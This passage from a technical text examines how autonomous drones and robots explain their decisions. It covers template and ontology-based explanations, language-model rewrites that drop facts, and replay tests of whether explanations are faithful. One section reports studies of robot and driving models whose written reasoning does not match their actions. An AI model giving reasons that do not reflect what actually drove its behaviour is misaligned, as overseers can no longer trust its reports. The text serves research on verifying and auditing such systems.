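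The program can also leave out what the operator already knows, such as the planned destination. Kumar and Edan (2025) start from the idea that a robot should explain itself when a person's understanding of its state is wrong. They built four levels of explanation, based on what needs explaining and why the robot made a decision, with a dialogue that moves the user between levels. The drone's program records what it displayed, but not what the operator read. Someone who took over at 400 s may not know that pad A was the plan, so the program should show the background information again when the operator changes.

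The operator's remaining options depend on the time. If pad B is 1.1 km away and the drone flies at 10 m/s, the operator has 110 s to look at the camera pictures and choose another destination. The score and the age of the pad B observation are useful during that time because either could lead the operator to check something. After the landing, they belong in a maintenance report, and the screen should stop presenting them as part of a decision.

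A fact the operator can't change can still affect their choices. The alert can omit the battery level because the operator can't recharge the battery in flight. But if the operator selects the base as the new destination, the screen should immediately show that the base is out of reach on the remaining charge.

### Templates and ontology-based narratives

The simplest way to write the alert is a template with blanks, such as "Diverting to {destination}: {doubt} {object} near {pad}." A program fills the blanks from a query, and a rule inserts "possible" whenever the score is below, say, 0.9. The same facts always produce the same words, so engineers can test the wording before a flight. But they must write a template for every kind of diversion. If the only template covers objects near pads, a diversion caused by strong wind will produce no message or a wrong one.

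Even a short template can mislead an operator about the order of steps. *Generating Plan Explanations* describes a system that runs SPARQL queries on a stored plan and inserts the results into sentences. In its example, a robot builds a tower of blocks, and the instruction is to "place A on B and B on C". In the usual version of this puzzle, a robot can move only a block with nothing on top of it, so it has to put B on C first. Users in a survey rated the system's explanations highly, but their ratings wouldn't reveal a wrong order, which can be found by comparing the order of the steps in the sentence with their numbers in the plan.

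Ontology-based narratives need fewer handwritten sentences, because a program builds the text from the names and definitions in the ontology. An early example for robots is ARE-OCRA, which Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and Alenyà, in *Knowledge Representation for Explainability in Collaborative Robotics and Adaptation*, presented at a 2021 workshop. A person and a robot arm fill a tray with tokens. When the robot predicts a high risk of collision, it stops and yields to any push until the person tells it to continue. ARE-OCRA can explain this change of plan at three levels of abstraction:

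1. It lists the relevant triples, for ontology experts who are debugging the system.
2. It joins related triples into longer sentences, which still contain names such as `CollisionRiskIsHigh` and `isPostconditionOf`.
3. It takes the ontology's plain-English definition of a plan adaptation and inserts the names of the robot, the risk, the two plans and the goal.

The most abstract version is the easiest to read, but it makes a causal claim that isn't in the triples, which list the high risk only as a postcondition of carrying out the first plan. The words "due to" come from the definition of plan adaptation, under which every adaptation results from the agent's evaluation of its situation. That is correct for the robot arm. But if a fault lost the planner's command to a drone and a low-battery routine then landed it at pad B, an explanation based on the same definition could wrongly give the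 blocked pad as the cause. The researchers had implemented only the step that turns triples into text and had not yet tested it with users.

*Robot explanatory narratives of collaborative and adaptive experiences* (2023) added a memory of past events and a specificity setting, which controls how many facts the text includes. Specificity differs from abstraction, which controls how technical the wording is. The paper describes the results of a pilot study of the texts' usefulness as promising. ACXON, the algorithm that compares two plans, is a later version of this method.

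ACXON's wording rules also need checking when somebody adds a new kind of fact. To make the text more readable, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues replace the relation "has worse quality value than" with "has a higher value than". This works for cost, duration and number of tasks, because lower is better for all three. It would fail if a drone company added the charge left on landing, where higher is better. If flying to base would leave 7 points and flying to pad B would leave 22, the base has the worse value, but ACXON would say it has the higher one. A test with one quality where lower is better and one where higher is better would reveal the mistake.

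### A language model rewrites the narrative

These algorithms often produce text that is too long and awkward for an operator, and a language model can shorten it. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) tested this in February 2026 on a laboratory version of a factory task. A person and a robot arm with a camera inspected trays of 12 metal cases for solid-state drives. If the robot's confidence about a case was below a threshold, it left the case for the person to review.

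The researchers recorded 18 runs with one person, varying the threshold and the order of the person's actions. For each run, they stored the number of inspections, the total time and a "cost", which was the number of times the robot was unsure. They classified a value as typical if it fell within the narrowest range that covered at least 68% of the runs, and a run as typical only if all three of its values were.

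The 18 runs form 153 pairs. ACXON generated a comparison of each pair at three levels of specificity, and these texts were the baseline. A language model with 20 billion parameters, gpt-oss:20b, then rewrote them under instructions to shorten each text, use easier language and keep the meaning.

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, ACXON | 28 | 741.7 | 1,788.6 |
| Words, language model | 18.7 | 104.7 | 131.8 |
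| Reading ease, ACXON | 87 | 67.6 | 48.2 |
| Reading ease, language model | 86.3 | 80.7 | 84.6 |
| Similarity of the two texts | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

At 150 words a minute, listening to a level 3 text takes about 12 minutes in ACXON's version and 53 seconds in the model's. All the differences in length and reading ease were statistically significant except the one in reading ease at level 1, where both versions were already easy to read.

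None of these measures tests whether anyone understood the explanation or made a better decision. The reading-ease score is the Flesch formula:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

"Pad A is clear" scores about 118, close to the maximum of 121.22, whether or not pad A is clear.

The similarity measure is also weaker than the researchers' term "semantic similarity" suggests. A program counts how often each word occurs in each text, ignoring very common words, and treats the counts as two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*. The cosine similarity is (*a*·*b*) / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 if the words occur in the same proportions and 0 if the texts share none of these words. Word order has no effect, so "The drone left pad A for pad B" and "The drone left pad B for pad A" have a similarity of 1. The researchers' software library has a built-in list of common English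 words that includes "not". If they used that list to choose which words to ignore, deleting a "not" would have no effect either.

These scores can miss omissions like the one in the published example. The model's first explanation said that plan Y was atypical. When a user asked for a shorter version, the model kept "typical" for plan X but dropped "atypical" for plan Y. Across all pairs, asking for a shorter text cut the average at level 3, the most detailed setting, from 120.7 to 61 words, slightly below the 63.4 words at level 2, the middle setting.

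Both versions of the example also give the cost as 0 for plan X and 3 for plan Y, without explaining that "cost" means the number of times the robot was unsure. The explanation was already missing from ACXON's text, before the language model became involved. The omission matters because ACXON's rules treat a lower cost as better. A robot with a lower confidence threshold is unsure less often and asks for fewer second inspections. Its run can therefore be rated lower in cost, shorter and better even if it passes damaged cases, because none of the three stored qualities measures whether the inspection was correct.

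One rewrite, for a pair at level 3, failed badly: the model turned 4,876 words into 941, most of them in a list of individual differences, and the reading-ease score fell from −18 to −147. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues found the failure by looking through the texts, and they advise users of the method to do the same and adjust the instructions.

Producing an explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds, measured informally on a desktop computer with a graphics card. A drone flying at 10 m/s covers 100 to 200 m in that time. A template should therefore produce the alert, and a language model is better suited to the longer explanations that people read later.

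### Checking a rewrite against the trace

Suppose a language model receives the full account of the diversion and returns this sentence: "The drone spotted a person near pad A and, because its battery was low, flew to pad B, which was clear." Comparing the sentence with the trace one statement at a time shows that it is less faithful than it seems, even though it reads well and almost every important word in it has a counterpart in the account.

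| Statement in the rewrite | What the trace contains | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| There was a person near pad A | A camera label "person", scored 0.62 | Hides uncertainty |
| The drone flew to pad B because its battery was low | The battery had enough charge for pad B, under R3 | Adds a cause |
| Pad B was clear | An observation at 60 s, with none since | Drops the time |
| (Nothing) | Pad A was blocked, under R1 and R2 | Drops a condition |

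The false cause is the hardest to detect. The battery level appears in the proof tree because 31% was enough to reach pad B, so a program that only checks for a link between the battery and the diversion will find one. In a replay with the battery at 100%, the drone still leaves pad A, so a low battery wasn't the reason.

A checking program could work through these steps:

1. Ask the model to attach the number of a trace entry to every statement, and reject any statement without one.
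2. Compare names, numbers, times and negations with that entry exactly.
3. Test each causal claim with a replay in which the supposed cause is different.
4. Go through the trace in the other direction, with a list of items that the text must include, such as low scores, old observations and anything the drone assumed because no evidence contradicted it.
5. If the text fails any step, show the template's version instead.

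The fourth step is necessary because a text that leaves things out can still pass the other steps. For example, "The drone flew to pad B" is correct but gives no reason. The people who wrote the competency questions should supply the list of required items, which should differ between the alert and the engineer's account.

A second language model could match statements to entries when the wording varies, but it might miss the same things as the first. Developers can measure this by planting errors, such as swapped pads or a missing "possible". The recorder should also store the exact text the operator saw, because a language model may word the same trace differently next time.

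### Explanations from several drones, some of them wrong

When a robot misperceives something, an explanation that accurately reports what it perceived still has to help someone notice the mistake. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) tested this with simulated search missions. The operator's screen showed a map, live video from up to four drones, and short messages beside each drone, for example that it had detected mist and was flying lower and slower.

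In a first design exercise, 26 students watched recorded missions, and 83% couldn't understand or check all the events happening at once. The researchers then put the event and the drone's response in one short message. A larger box with more detail and images from the video appeared only when the drone's confidence was below a threshold.

In the main study, 78 online workers without drone experience each watched one video of about 90 seconds. The researchers froze the video after a drone had explained its behaviour, and the participants then answered questions about the mission and rated their workload. The table gives the average share of the mission's status that they perceived correctly.

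| Video | Status perceived correctly | Median workload |
|---|---|---|
| One drone mistakes an object for a person and tracks it | 23% | 66 |
| One drone correctly detects mist | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| One drone correctly detects a person, another wrongly detects mist; brief explanations | 39.5% | 86 |
| The same two events; detailed explanations | 32% | 84.5 |
| Two drones act correctly, and one asks for manual control | 49% | 74 |

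Seven people with drone experience watched all five videos. Five of them wrongly accepted that there was a person in the first video.

The study can't establish Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's conclusion that explanations made people more inclined to accept the drones' mistakes, because every video included an explanation. The first two videos also differ in more than whether the drone was right. Ten of the 15 comments about difficulty recognising objects in the video came from people who watched the first one, so some of them may not have been able to see what the object was. The results do show that people often failed to notice a wrong perception even with an explanation on the screen.

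Brief explanations seemed to work better than detailed ones when two events happened at once. With brief explanations, 64% of the online workers were aware of both events and understood the drones' responses, compared with 48% with detailed ones. Each video had about 16 viewers on average, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Brief explanations didn't reduce workload.

People also checked the drones' videos less when there were more events. Just over 80% looked at the video or mentioned wanting to when there was a single event, but only about 20% reported viewing both drones' videos when there were two events, one of them false. A request for help was easier to notice. In the last video, a blinking icon drew attention to a drone that needed manual control, and six of the seven experienced people noticed the failure and would have taken over.

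The researchers recommend prioritising uncertain actions and those that could jeopardise the mission. They also suggest limiting each explanation to four pieces of information, because participants correctly reported about four details on average.

If a drone shows images only when its confidence is low, the operator gets the least evidence when the drone is wrong but its confidence is high. In the third video, the false report of mist had high confidence and so came without images. The delivery drone's alert should include a picture of o17 whatever its confidence score, because wrongly overriding the diversion could endanger someone.

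### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Experiments outside robotics have included the missing comparison. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and their results were no better than with the system's advice and confidence alone. The participants were under less time pressure than an operator and judged text instead of a moving machine.

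Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can also reduce over-reliance. Across their experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested route easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers than without an explanation. Effort may explain the difference between these results. People tend to skip checking an explanation if it is nearly as much work as solving the problem.

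By this reasoning, "person, 0.62" is a poor aid for the operator, who can't check the number. An enlarged picture of o17 is better, because most people can quickly tell a coat from a person in a clear image. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance on advice by making people think before accepting it, for example by asking for their own decision first. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A drone company could show the picture before the label, but this takes extra time while the drone is flying.

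Those ratings are another reason not to judge explanations by how much people like them. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) tracked users' understanding of a robot week by week. They measured how accurate that understanding was and how well users thought they understood the robot, because they expected the two to diverge.

A test of how operators use explanations needs to count both the false alarms they accept and the correct diversions they override. Suppose operators review 50 recorded diversions, 10 of them caused by false detections. Without explanations, they override 4 of the 10 false alarms and 2 of the 40 correct diversions. With explanations that emphasise doubt, they override 8 of the false alarms but also 20 of the correct diversions. They catch twice as many false alarms, but if landing near a person is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary diversion,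 the total loss rises from 6 + 2 × 50 = 106 to 2 + 20 × 50 = 1,002.

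## Checking that the explanation matches what the machine did

Comparing an explanation with the trace catches mistakes in the wording, but an engineer has to check separately whether the facts in the trace were true and whether the reasoning in it had any effect on the drone.

### Validity, truth and faithfulness

| Test | Requirement | How to check | Diversion at 412 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The conclusion follows from the cited facts and rules | Run a proof checker on the trace | Pass, if the tree explains why no nearer destination qualified |
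| Truth | The cited facts were true | Look at the photograph or visit the pad | Fail, because o17 was a coat |
| Faithfulness | The cited facts and rules produced the action | Change them and see whether the action changes | Pass, if the drone acted on the planner's command |

Passing one test is little evidence that an explanation will pass the others. Suppose a real person had been standing near pad A, a software fault had lost the diversion command, and the low-battery routine had then landed the drone at pad B. The trace would be valid and its facts true, but the explanation would give the wrong cause. In the coat example, the explanation gives the right cause, even though the fact it cites was false.

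The failures also need different repairs. An invalid proof suggests a fault in the reasoner, and a false fact suggests a fault in a sensor or the detector. If an explanation is unfaithful, the fault may be in the program that writes explanations or in the link between the planner and the flight controller.

A company could pass the truth test too easily by rewording its explanations to describe only what the knowledge base contained. "The knowledge base contained the fact that o17 was a person" is true if it matches the log, even if o17 was not a person. The operator should see this wording, but an assessor should test whether o17 was a person.

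### Changing one fact at a time

To test faithfulness, an engineer changes part of the record and replays the decision:

1. Replay the decision unchanged and confirm that it gives the same action. If any of the software uses random numbers, repeat this step to find out how often the action changes by itself.
2. Make a change that shouldn't matter, such as renaming o17 to o99.
3. Remove or alter one fact that the explanation cites, clear all derived conclusions, and replay.
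4. Restore that fact and repeat step 3 for each of the other cited facts.
5. Do the same with facts that the explanation leaves out.

For the diversion, the results might look like this.

| Change | Action in the replay | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| None | Divert to pad B | The replay matches the flight |
| o17 renamed to o99 | Divert to pad B | The name has no effect, as expected |
| Camera label for o17 removed | Continue to pad A | The label mattered |
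| Distance of o17 raised from 18 m to 35 m | Continue to pad A | The distance mattered |
| Battery raised from 31% to 60% | Divert to pad B | A low battery wasn't the reason |
| Battery lowered from 31% to 18% | Continue to pad A | The drone needed enough charge to reach pad B |
| Wind, not in the trace, raised from 4 to 12 m/s | Divert to pad B | The trace was right to leave out the wind |

The engineer has to remove the camera label, because if they delete only "o17 is a person", R0 will derive it again from the label and o17 will wrongly appear to have made no difference. The size and direction of a change matter too, as the two battery rows show. An engineer who tried only 60% might conclude that the battery was irrelevant.

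Step 5 can find conditions that nobody wrote as rules. Suppose a programmer had added a line to the planner that cancels diversions in winds above 10 m/s. Raising the wind speed to 12 m/s would then keep the drone on its way to pad A, although none of the five rules mentions wind. The engineer should apply step 5 to the full account, because a short alert deliberately leaves out facts such as the status of pad B and will always fail.

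With 200 facts and 10 ms per replay, testing the facts one at a time takes 2 s, and testing all 19,900 pairs takes a little over three minutes.

Replaying the rules alone can miss a wrong explanation. In the case of the lost command, removing the label for o17 would still change the conclusion from pad B to pad A, so the explanation would pass. To catch the error, the engineer has to run the planner and the flight controller together in a simulator. If the simulated drone lands at pad B with or without o17, something else sent it there. A rare fault may not recur in the simulator, so the engineer should also check that the flight controller's log contains the command.

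### When removing either person changes nothing

The procedure gives a misleading result in the variant with a second person, o18, 25 m from pad A. Removing only o17 or only o18 leaves the other person blocking the pad, so the drone still diverts. A tester who follows the steps literally will conclude that people had nothing to do with the diversion. When both are removed, the drone continues to pad A.

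Philosophers call this overdetermination. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with it in their formal definition of causation by allowing a tester to change some other facts first. Removing o17 changes the action once o18 has been removed, so o17 counts as part of the cause. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the fact being tested. o17's responsibility is 1 when nobody else is near the pad, 1/2 when only o18 is also there, and 1/10 when nine other people are.

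If the list of justifications for "pad A is blocked" is complete, it shows which sets of facts to remove together, so the tester doesn't have to try every combination.

Even then, only the original trace can show which person the reasoner used, because the replay gives identical results for o17 and o18.

### Rules written or fitted afterwards

The rules in the delivery drone's trace are the ones it used to choose pad B, whereas other systems explain a machine's behavior with a second set of rules that never controlled the machine.

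An early example is MIRIAM, a chat interface for an underwater vehicle, described in *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018). An expert watched videos of missions and said aloud why the vehicle was doing what it did, and the researchers turned this commentary into a decision tree. When an operator asks a "why" question, MIRIAM compares the tree with the mission's status and history and returns the possible reasons, each with high, medium or low confidence. When asked why the vehicle was spiralling up, it gave two possible reasons, getting a GPS fix and reaching a safe depth of 5 m, each with medium confidence. When asked again later, it gave only the GPS fix, with high confidence.

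This method works with any control software, including neural networks, and the expert comes from the same group as the operators, so the operators should understand the answers. But the tree contains the expert's beliefs about the vehicle. If a software update changes when the vehicle surfaces, MIRIAM will keep giving the old reasons, possibly with high confidence. An intervention test would have to change the conditions in a simulator and watch the vehicle, because changing them in the tree wouldn't show how the vehicle responds.

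In *Evolving Rule-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Keneni, Kaur and colleagues (2019) used fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true, to steer a drone around bad weather and enemy positions. They then recorded three missions and fitted a "reverse model" made of explanatory rules to the data. Its inputs include the drone's position, heading and decision to steer away, and its outputs are the weather and the distance to the enemy. The final version has six rules and a root-mean-square error below 0.05.

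The reverse model infers from the drone's actions what it probably encountered. If a broken rudder made the drone turn, the model would still produce a weather condition and an enemy distance. The researchers also had the rules that steered the drone, and a trace of those rules would have explained its behavior more directly.

*Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes COGLE, a project in which users choose which of two AI-controlled drones should deliver supplies in mountainous terrain. The "why" explanations describe each drone's competencies, which the researchers identified through counterfactual experiments. These explanations also come after the fact, but they are better founded than commentary because they come from tests of the drones themselves. They can't establish why a drone took a particular turn, because they describe only what it is generally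 good at.

COGLE's researchers also tested whether explanations helped people judge for themselves which drone was better for a mission. Explanations given after each decision had only a small effect. The explanations may have been at fault, but the missions were also complicated, and even a faithful explanation can be hard to learn from.

Developers often defend fitted rules by reporting how often the rules' predictions match the machine's behavior. Suppose a drone diverts on 40 of 1,000 landings. A rule that always predicts no diversion matches the drone's behavior 96% of the time but explains none of the diversions. Developers should report the match rate for diversions separately, and also report it for flights they didn't use to fit the rules.

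### Robots that write their own reasons

A growing number of robots have no action rules to trace, such as those controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Some of these models write a few sentences of reasoning before each movement. The text resembles a trace, but the network can also use the images directly, so the reasons in the text may have little to do with the movement.

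Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested this by replacing the reasoning text of DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. They ran the same 100 simulated tasks with each kind of text.

| Reasoning supplied to the model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Its own, with the intended action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
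| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, although the test could have missed a real effect of up to about 10 percentage points. The arm's movements depended on the text but did not follow its meaning. Reversing the intended action changed 18.8% of the gripper commands, about the same as removing the text altogether (18.6%).

Karnik and colleagues also compared the model's stated intentions to grasp or release with what the gripper did next. The gripper moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and moved no more than 2 mm in the other 76.1%. Some of the cases with little or no movement may not be mismatches, since the gripper could already have been closed or the arm still on its way to the object. The movements in the opposite direction are stronger evidence of a mismatch.

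The same researchers built software that predicts when the reasoning is going wrong and steers the model towards better wording. With it, 90.2% of the model's claims about whether the arm was holding something were correct, up from 69.3%. But the success rate over 1,509 simulated tasks barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%. The gripper's movement matched the stated intention in 14.0% of cases, up from 9.0%, and went in the opposite direction in 10.4%, down from 14.9%. In about 76% of cases the gripper still hardly moved.

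Their results for a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, were more encouraging. In one scene, the model's text mentioned a green light for traffic going straight, although the car was turning left and its arrow was yellow. When the researchers supplied reasoning about the arrow, the planned path slowed to a stop. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the steering software cut the share of drives with a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%.

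*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a test in which contradictory reasoning left Alpamayo 1.5's path unchanged, but the test used only one scene. The model may follow its written reasoning in some situations and ignore it in others. If so, a demonstration on a few scenes can't establish that its explanations are faithful.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) use a more careful procedure to test four driving models. They change the meaning of the model's text, for example from "stop for the pedestrian" to "the path is clear", and measure how far the planned path moves. They also measure how far it moves when they only paraphrase the text, because a network may react to any new wording. The effect of the meaning is the difference between the two movements. If a reversed decision moves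 the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.7 m, only 0.2 m is due to the meaning.

In all four models, changing the meaning of the reason had a small effect compared with blanking the camera images. This is a demanding comparison because blanking removes all of the car's visual input. A reason could have a much smaller effect and still matter.

Their second test removes an object from the images. If the model's reasoning cites a stopped truck, an image editor erases the truck along with its shadow and reflections, and the model then generates new reasoning and a new path. An engineer could do the same for the delivery drone by erasing the coat from the image and running the detector again. This would test the camera, the detector and the rules together, whereas deleting the label tests only the rules.

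Checking that the text and the movement agree is easier than testing whether the text determines the movement, but it is weaker evidence. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish *behavioural* faithfulness, which an assessor can judge from the recorded text and action, from *mechanistic* faithfulness, which requires that changing the text changes the action accordingly. They prove that, under their definitions, a mechanistically faithful model always produces consistent text. Consistent text does not prove mechanistic faithfulness, because a network can select a movement without relying on the text and still generate a matching reason.

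They trained a driving model to be more consistent, then added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The model's text and path were both appropriate in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. Another AI model, Gemini, also judged the responses.

### What rules can explain about a learned policy

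Engineers can add a symbolic layer (software that works with explicit facts and rules) to a network that controls a robot. What the layer can explain depends on where they connect it.

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers called linear probes to translate the activity in each of the 33 hidden layers of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, into facts such as `on(bowl, plate)`. Most probes were more than 90% accurate. The facts go into the belief store of DIARC, a rule-based robot architecture, which could then detect contradictions, such as a bowl that seems to be on a plate and in a drawer at the same time.

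That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the training and test data came from 50 successful runs of ten similar tasks, and most objects never moved. Lu and colleagues discarded facts that were true less than 1% or more than 99% of the time, but a probe that always answers "false" would still be 95% accurate on a fact that is true 5% of the time. They acknowledge that their data lacked variety.

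A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. `grasped(bowl)` may appear in the belief store just before the arm lifts without being the reason it lifts. To test this, an engineer would have to alter the network's activity so that the probe reads "not grasped", and see whether the arm still lifts. Lu and colleagues didn't run such a test, so the layer can so far only describe what the network seems to represent, not explain the movement.

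An explanation based on rules is more credible when those rules filter the machine's actions. If a rule rejects a path because it enters a restricted zone, the rule is the reason the drone didn't take that path. The rule doesn't explain why the network proposed that path, or why it preferred the one the drone took instead. *Do What You Say* (2025), as Karnik and colleagues describe it, uses a similar remedy. It chooses, from several candidate actions, one that follows the robot's written plan, so the plan affects which candidate the robot carries out.

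The survey *Integrating Neurosymbolic AI in Advanced Air Mobility* (Acharya, Sharifi and colleagues, 2025) describes rules, often based on US aviation regulations, that filter out a network's unsafe actions during training. Unless the rules also run in flight, there will be no rule trace to show the operator, even if the network has learned to obey them. The survey lists scalability, robustness and compliance with aviation standards as unsolved problems.

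Rules can also monitor the source of false facts. *Transparent Assessment of Automated Human Detection in Aerial Images via Explainable AI* (Narteni, Mongelli and colleagues, 2025) studies rule-based models that monitor how well a neural network detects people in aerial images. A rule in such a model might flag the detector as unreliable for small upright objects at dusk. That warning could prompt the operator to check the picture, though it wouldn't explain why the detector labelled the coat as a person.

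### Checking a drone's behaviour against rules as it flies

Runtime verification avoids much of this difficulty because it checks what the machine does, regardless of how the machine decides. In *Rule-Based Verification of Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Sieber, Vieira da Silva and colleagues (2024) built a runtime verification system that compares a drone's current behaviour with rules in an ontology and warns the operator about violations. They treat the software that plans and flies the mission as a black box, so that software could be a neural network.

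Their method turns a regulation into a rule in five stages. An EU regulation limits drones of class C3 to an altitude of 120 m, for example:

1. Restate the limit for the present moment: the drone's current altitude is not greater than 120 m.
2. Turn it into an error condition: if this is not so, there is an error.
3. Replace the wording with terms from the ontology, such as `C3UAV` and `hasCurrentAltitude`.
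4. Work out which ways of failing the condition are unsafe, and keep only those.
5. Classify the error as a hazard, danger or harm, with a severity.

In SWRL, the result looks roughly like this:

```
C3UAV(?u) ^ hasCurrentAltitude(?u, ?h) ^ greaterThan(?h, 120)
  -> causes(?u, MinorHarm)
```

Stage 4 needs care because the condition also fails if the drone has no recorded altitude, and the finished rule omits that case. If the altimeter stops reporting, the rule can't fire, and the operator gets no warning however high the drone flies. Sieber and colleagues stress that the absence of a warning doesn't prove that a drone is safe, because the rules and facts may be incomplete. A separate check for missing altitude readings would detect this failure.

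The verification software runs on a companion computer beside PX4, a widely used autopilot, and receives data through the robot software framework ROS 2. Each time the facts are updated, a reasoner applies the rules to them. The software can't steer the drone. When it reports a violation, the operator can send the drone to a safe landing point, land it immediately or ignore the warning.

The researchers tried it on two traffic-monitoring missions. The first was simulated over part of Hamburg. The drone sometimes flew over housing below the 100 m minimum because it was still climbing. The software reported a danger, and the operator chose to continue. The second mission used a real six-rotor drone on a test field, with distances and limits scaled down. Before take-off, the software found that the drone couldn't reach one of its five goals without breaking a rule, so the researchers removed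 that goal. During the flight, the drone entered a closed zone that stood for an outdoor swimming pool. The software warned the operator, who ordered an immediate landing, but by then the drone had flown further into the zone, and it landed there.

That landing shows that the method's main weakness is reporting a violation only after it has begun. Reasoning and human reaction add to the delay. Sieber and colleagues propose a warning distance made up of the distance flown while the operator reacts, the braking distance and a buffer. For speed *v*, reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, that is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) plus the buffer. At 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 3 s and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the warning must come 42.5 m plus the buffer before the zone.

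Two missions are too few to estimate how often the software misses violations or raises false alarms. The software also depends on official maps of restricted zones, which the researchers found to be partly incomplete or out of date. But its explanations are easy to test. If it gave a warning because the drone was above 120 m, lowering the recorded altitude should make the warning disappear. Although the trace accurately shows why the software gave the warning, it doesn't show why the drone climbed.

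### Criteria for accepting a system

An assessor who has to approve a drone needs figures for many decisions. The following invented results show how to calculate three of them.

| Criterion | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions with a trace | Actions with a complete trace ÷ actions in the flight controller's log | 388 of 400, or 97% |
| Agreement under replay | Replays with the action that the explanation predicts ÷ all replays | 285 of 300, or 95% |
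| Rate of false premises | Cited facts that were false ÷ cited facts checked | 30 of 1,500, or 2% |

The total number of actions for the first criterion has to come from the flight controller, because a reasoner's log contains only the actions that the reasoner ordered. If the total came from that log, the share of actions with a trace would be close to 100% even if the low-battery routine made half the landings. The assessor should also look at what the actions without a trace have in common. A share of 97% is a poor result if the 12 actions without a trace include every emergency landing.

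Evaluations should report agreement under replay separately for unchanged replays, replays with a cited fact removed, and replays with an omitted fact changed, because a developer could raise a combined average by adding easy cases. The assessor should choose the decisions and the changes, and include some decisions with more than one sufficient reason, such as the one involving two people near pad A. Even if 300 randomly chosen replays all agree, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

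The third criterion requires evidence from outside the knowledge base, such as photographs labelled by people or a survey of the pads. An explanation that cites more facts is more likely to include a false one, so the assessor should also count explanations with at least one false fact.

The error rate can be much higher for diversions than for all landings, because a false detection of a person causes a diversion. Suppose there are 10,000 landings, and a person is near the pad on 50 of them. The detector finds 48 of these people and also reports a person on 50 of the other landings. It is right more than 99% of the time, yet the explanations for 50 of the 98 diversions (51%) have a false premise.

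A strict limit on false premises could therefore make the drone more dangerous. If the company raises R0's threshold, the share of diversions with a false premise might drop to 20 of 64, or 31%, while the number of missed people rises from 2 to 6. The assessor should first set a limit on missed people and count them in ordinary landings, because when the drone misses a person, there is no diversion to explain.

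## Using the record after an accident

Suppose the delivery drone reaches pad B at 522 s and hits someone who sat down there after the camera last viewed the pad at 60 s. The investigator has only this one landing to explain, whereas an assessor can test hundreds of decisions. The company that built the drone holds much of the evidence, and the drone may soon overwrite its log.

### The order of work

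1. Secure the record and the software. Copy the recorder's memory before anyone restarts the drone, store a hash of each copy, and collect the versions in use (rule file 12, ontology 7 and detector 2.3). Ask for related records too, such as the log from the operator's console and any security video of the pad.
2. Align the clocks. The landing appears as a jolt in the drone's log and as a picture on the security video, which gives the difference between the two clocks. A second shared event, such as the rotors stopping, helps to confirm it.
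3. Rebuild what the knowledge base contained at each second that matters.
4. Compare those contents with evidence that the drone didn't produce.
5. List the rules that fired and the rules that should have fired.
6. Replay the decision with one thing changed at a time.

For the invented accident, steps 3 and 4 might give this comparison.

| Time | Knowledge base | Security video and ground crew |
|---|---|---|
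| 412 s | o17 is a person near pad A; pad B is clear, last viewed at 60 s | o17 is a coat; someone has been sitting on pad B since 300 s |
| 500 s | o17 is a coat; pad B is clear, last viewed at 60 s | The person is still on pad B |
| 522 s | Pad B is clear, last viewed at 60 s | The drone hits the person |

It helps to finish the middle column before watching the video. An investigator who has already seen the person on pad B will find it hard to judge how the old observation would have looked to an operator at 412 s.

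Step 5 is the hardest because a trace lists only the rules that fired. None of the five rules made the drone check pad B again before landing. A less obvious gap is that no rule made a diverted drone reconsider its destination, although the ground crew's correction at 500 s meant that pad A was no longer blocked. To find missing rules like these, the investigator needs to compare the rule file with another source, such as the company's landing procedure or reports of earlier accidents.

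Investigators have taken most of these steps with real vehicles. None of the vehicles described below is known to have run a formal ontology, but their software sorted objects or events into categories and acted on fixed conditions. The cases therefore show what investigators can and cannot learn from a record of concepts and rules.

### Changing labels in Tempe

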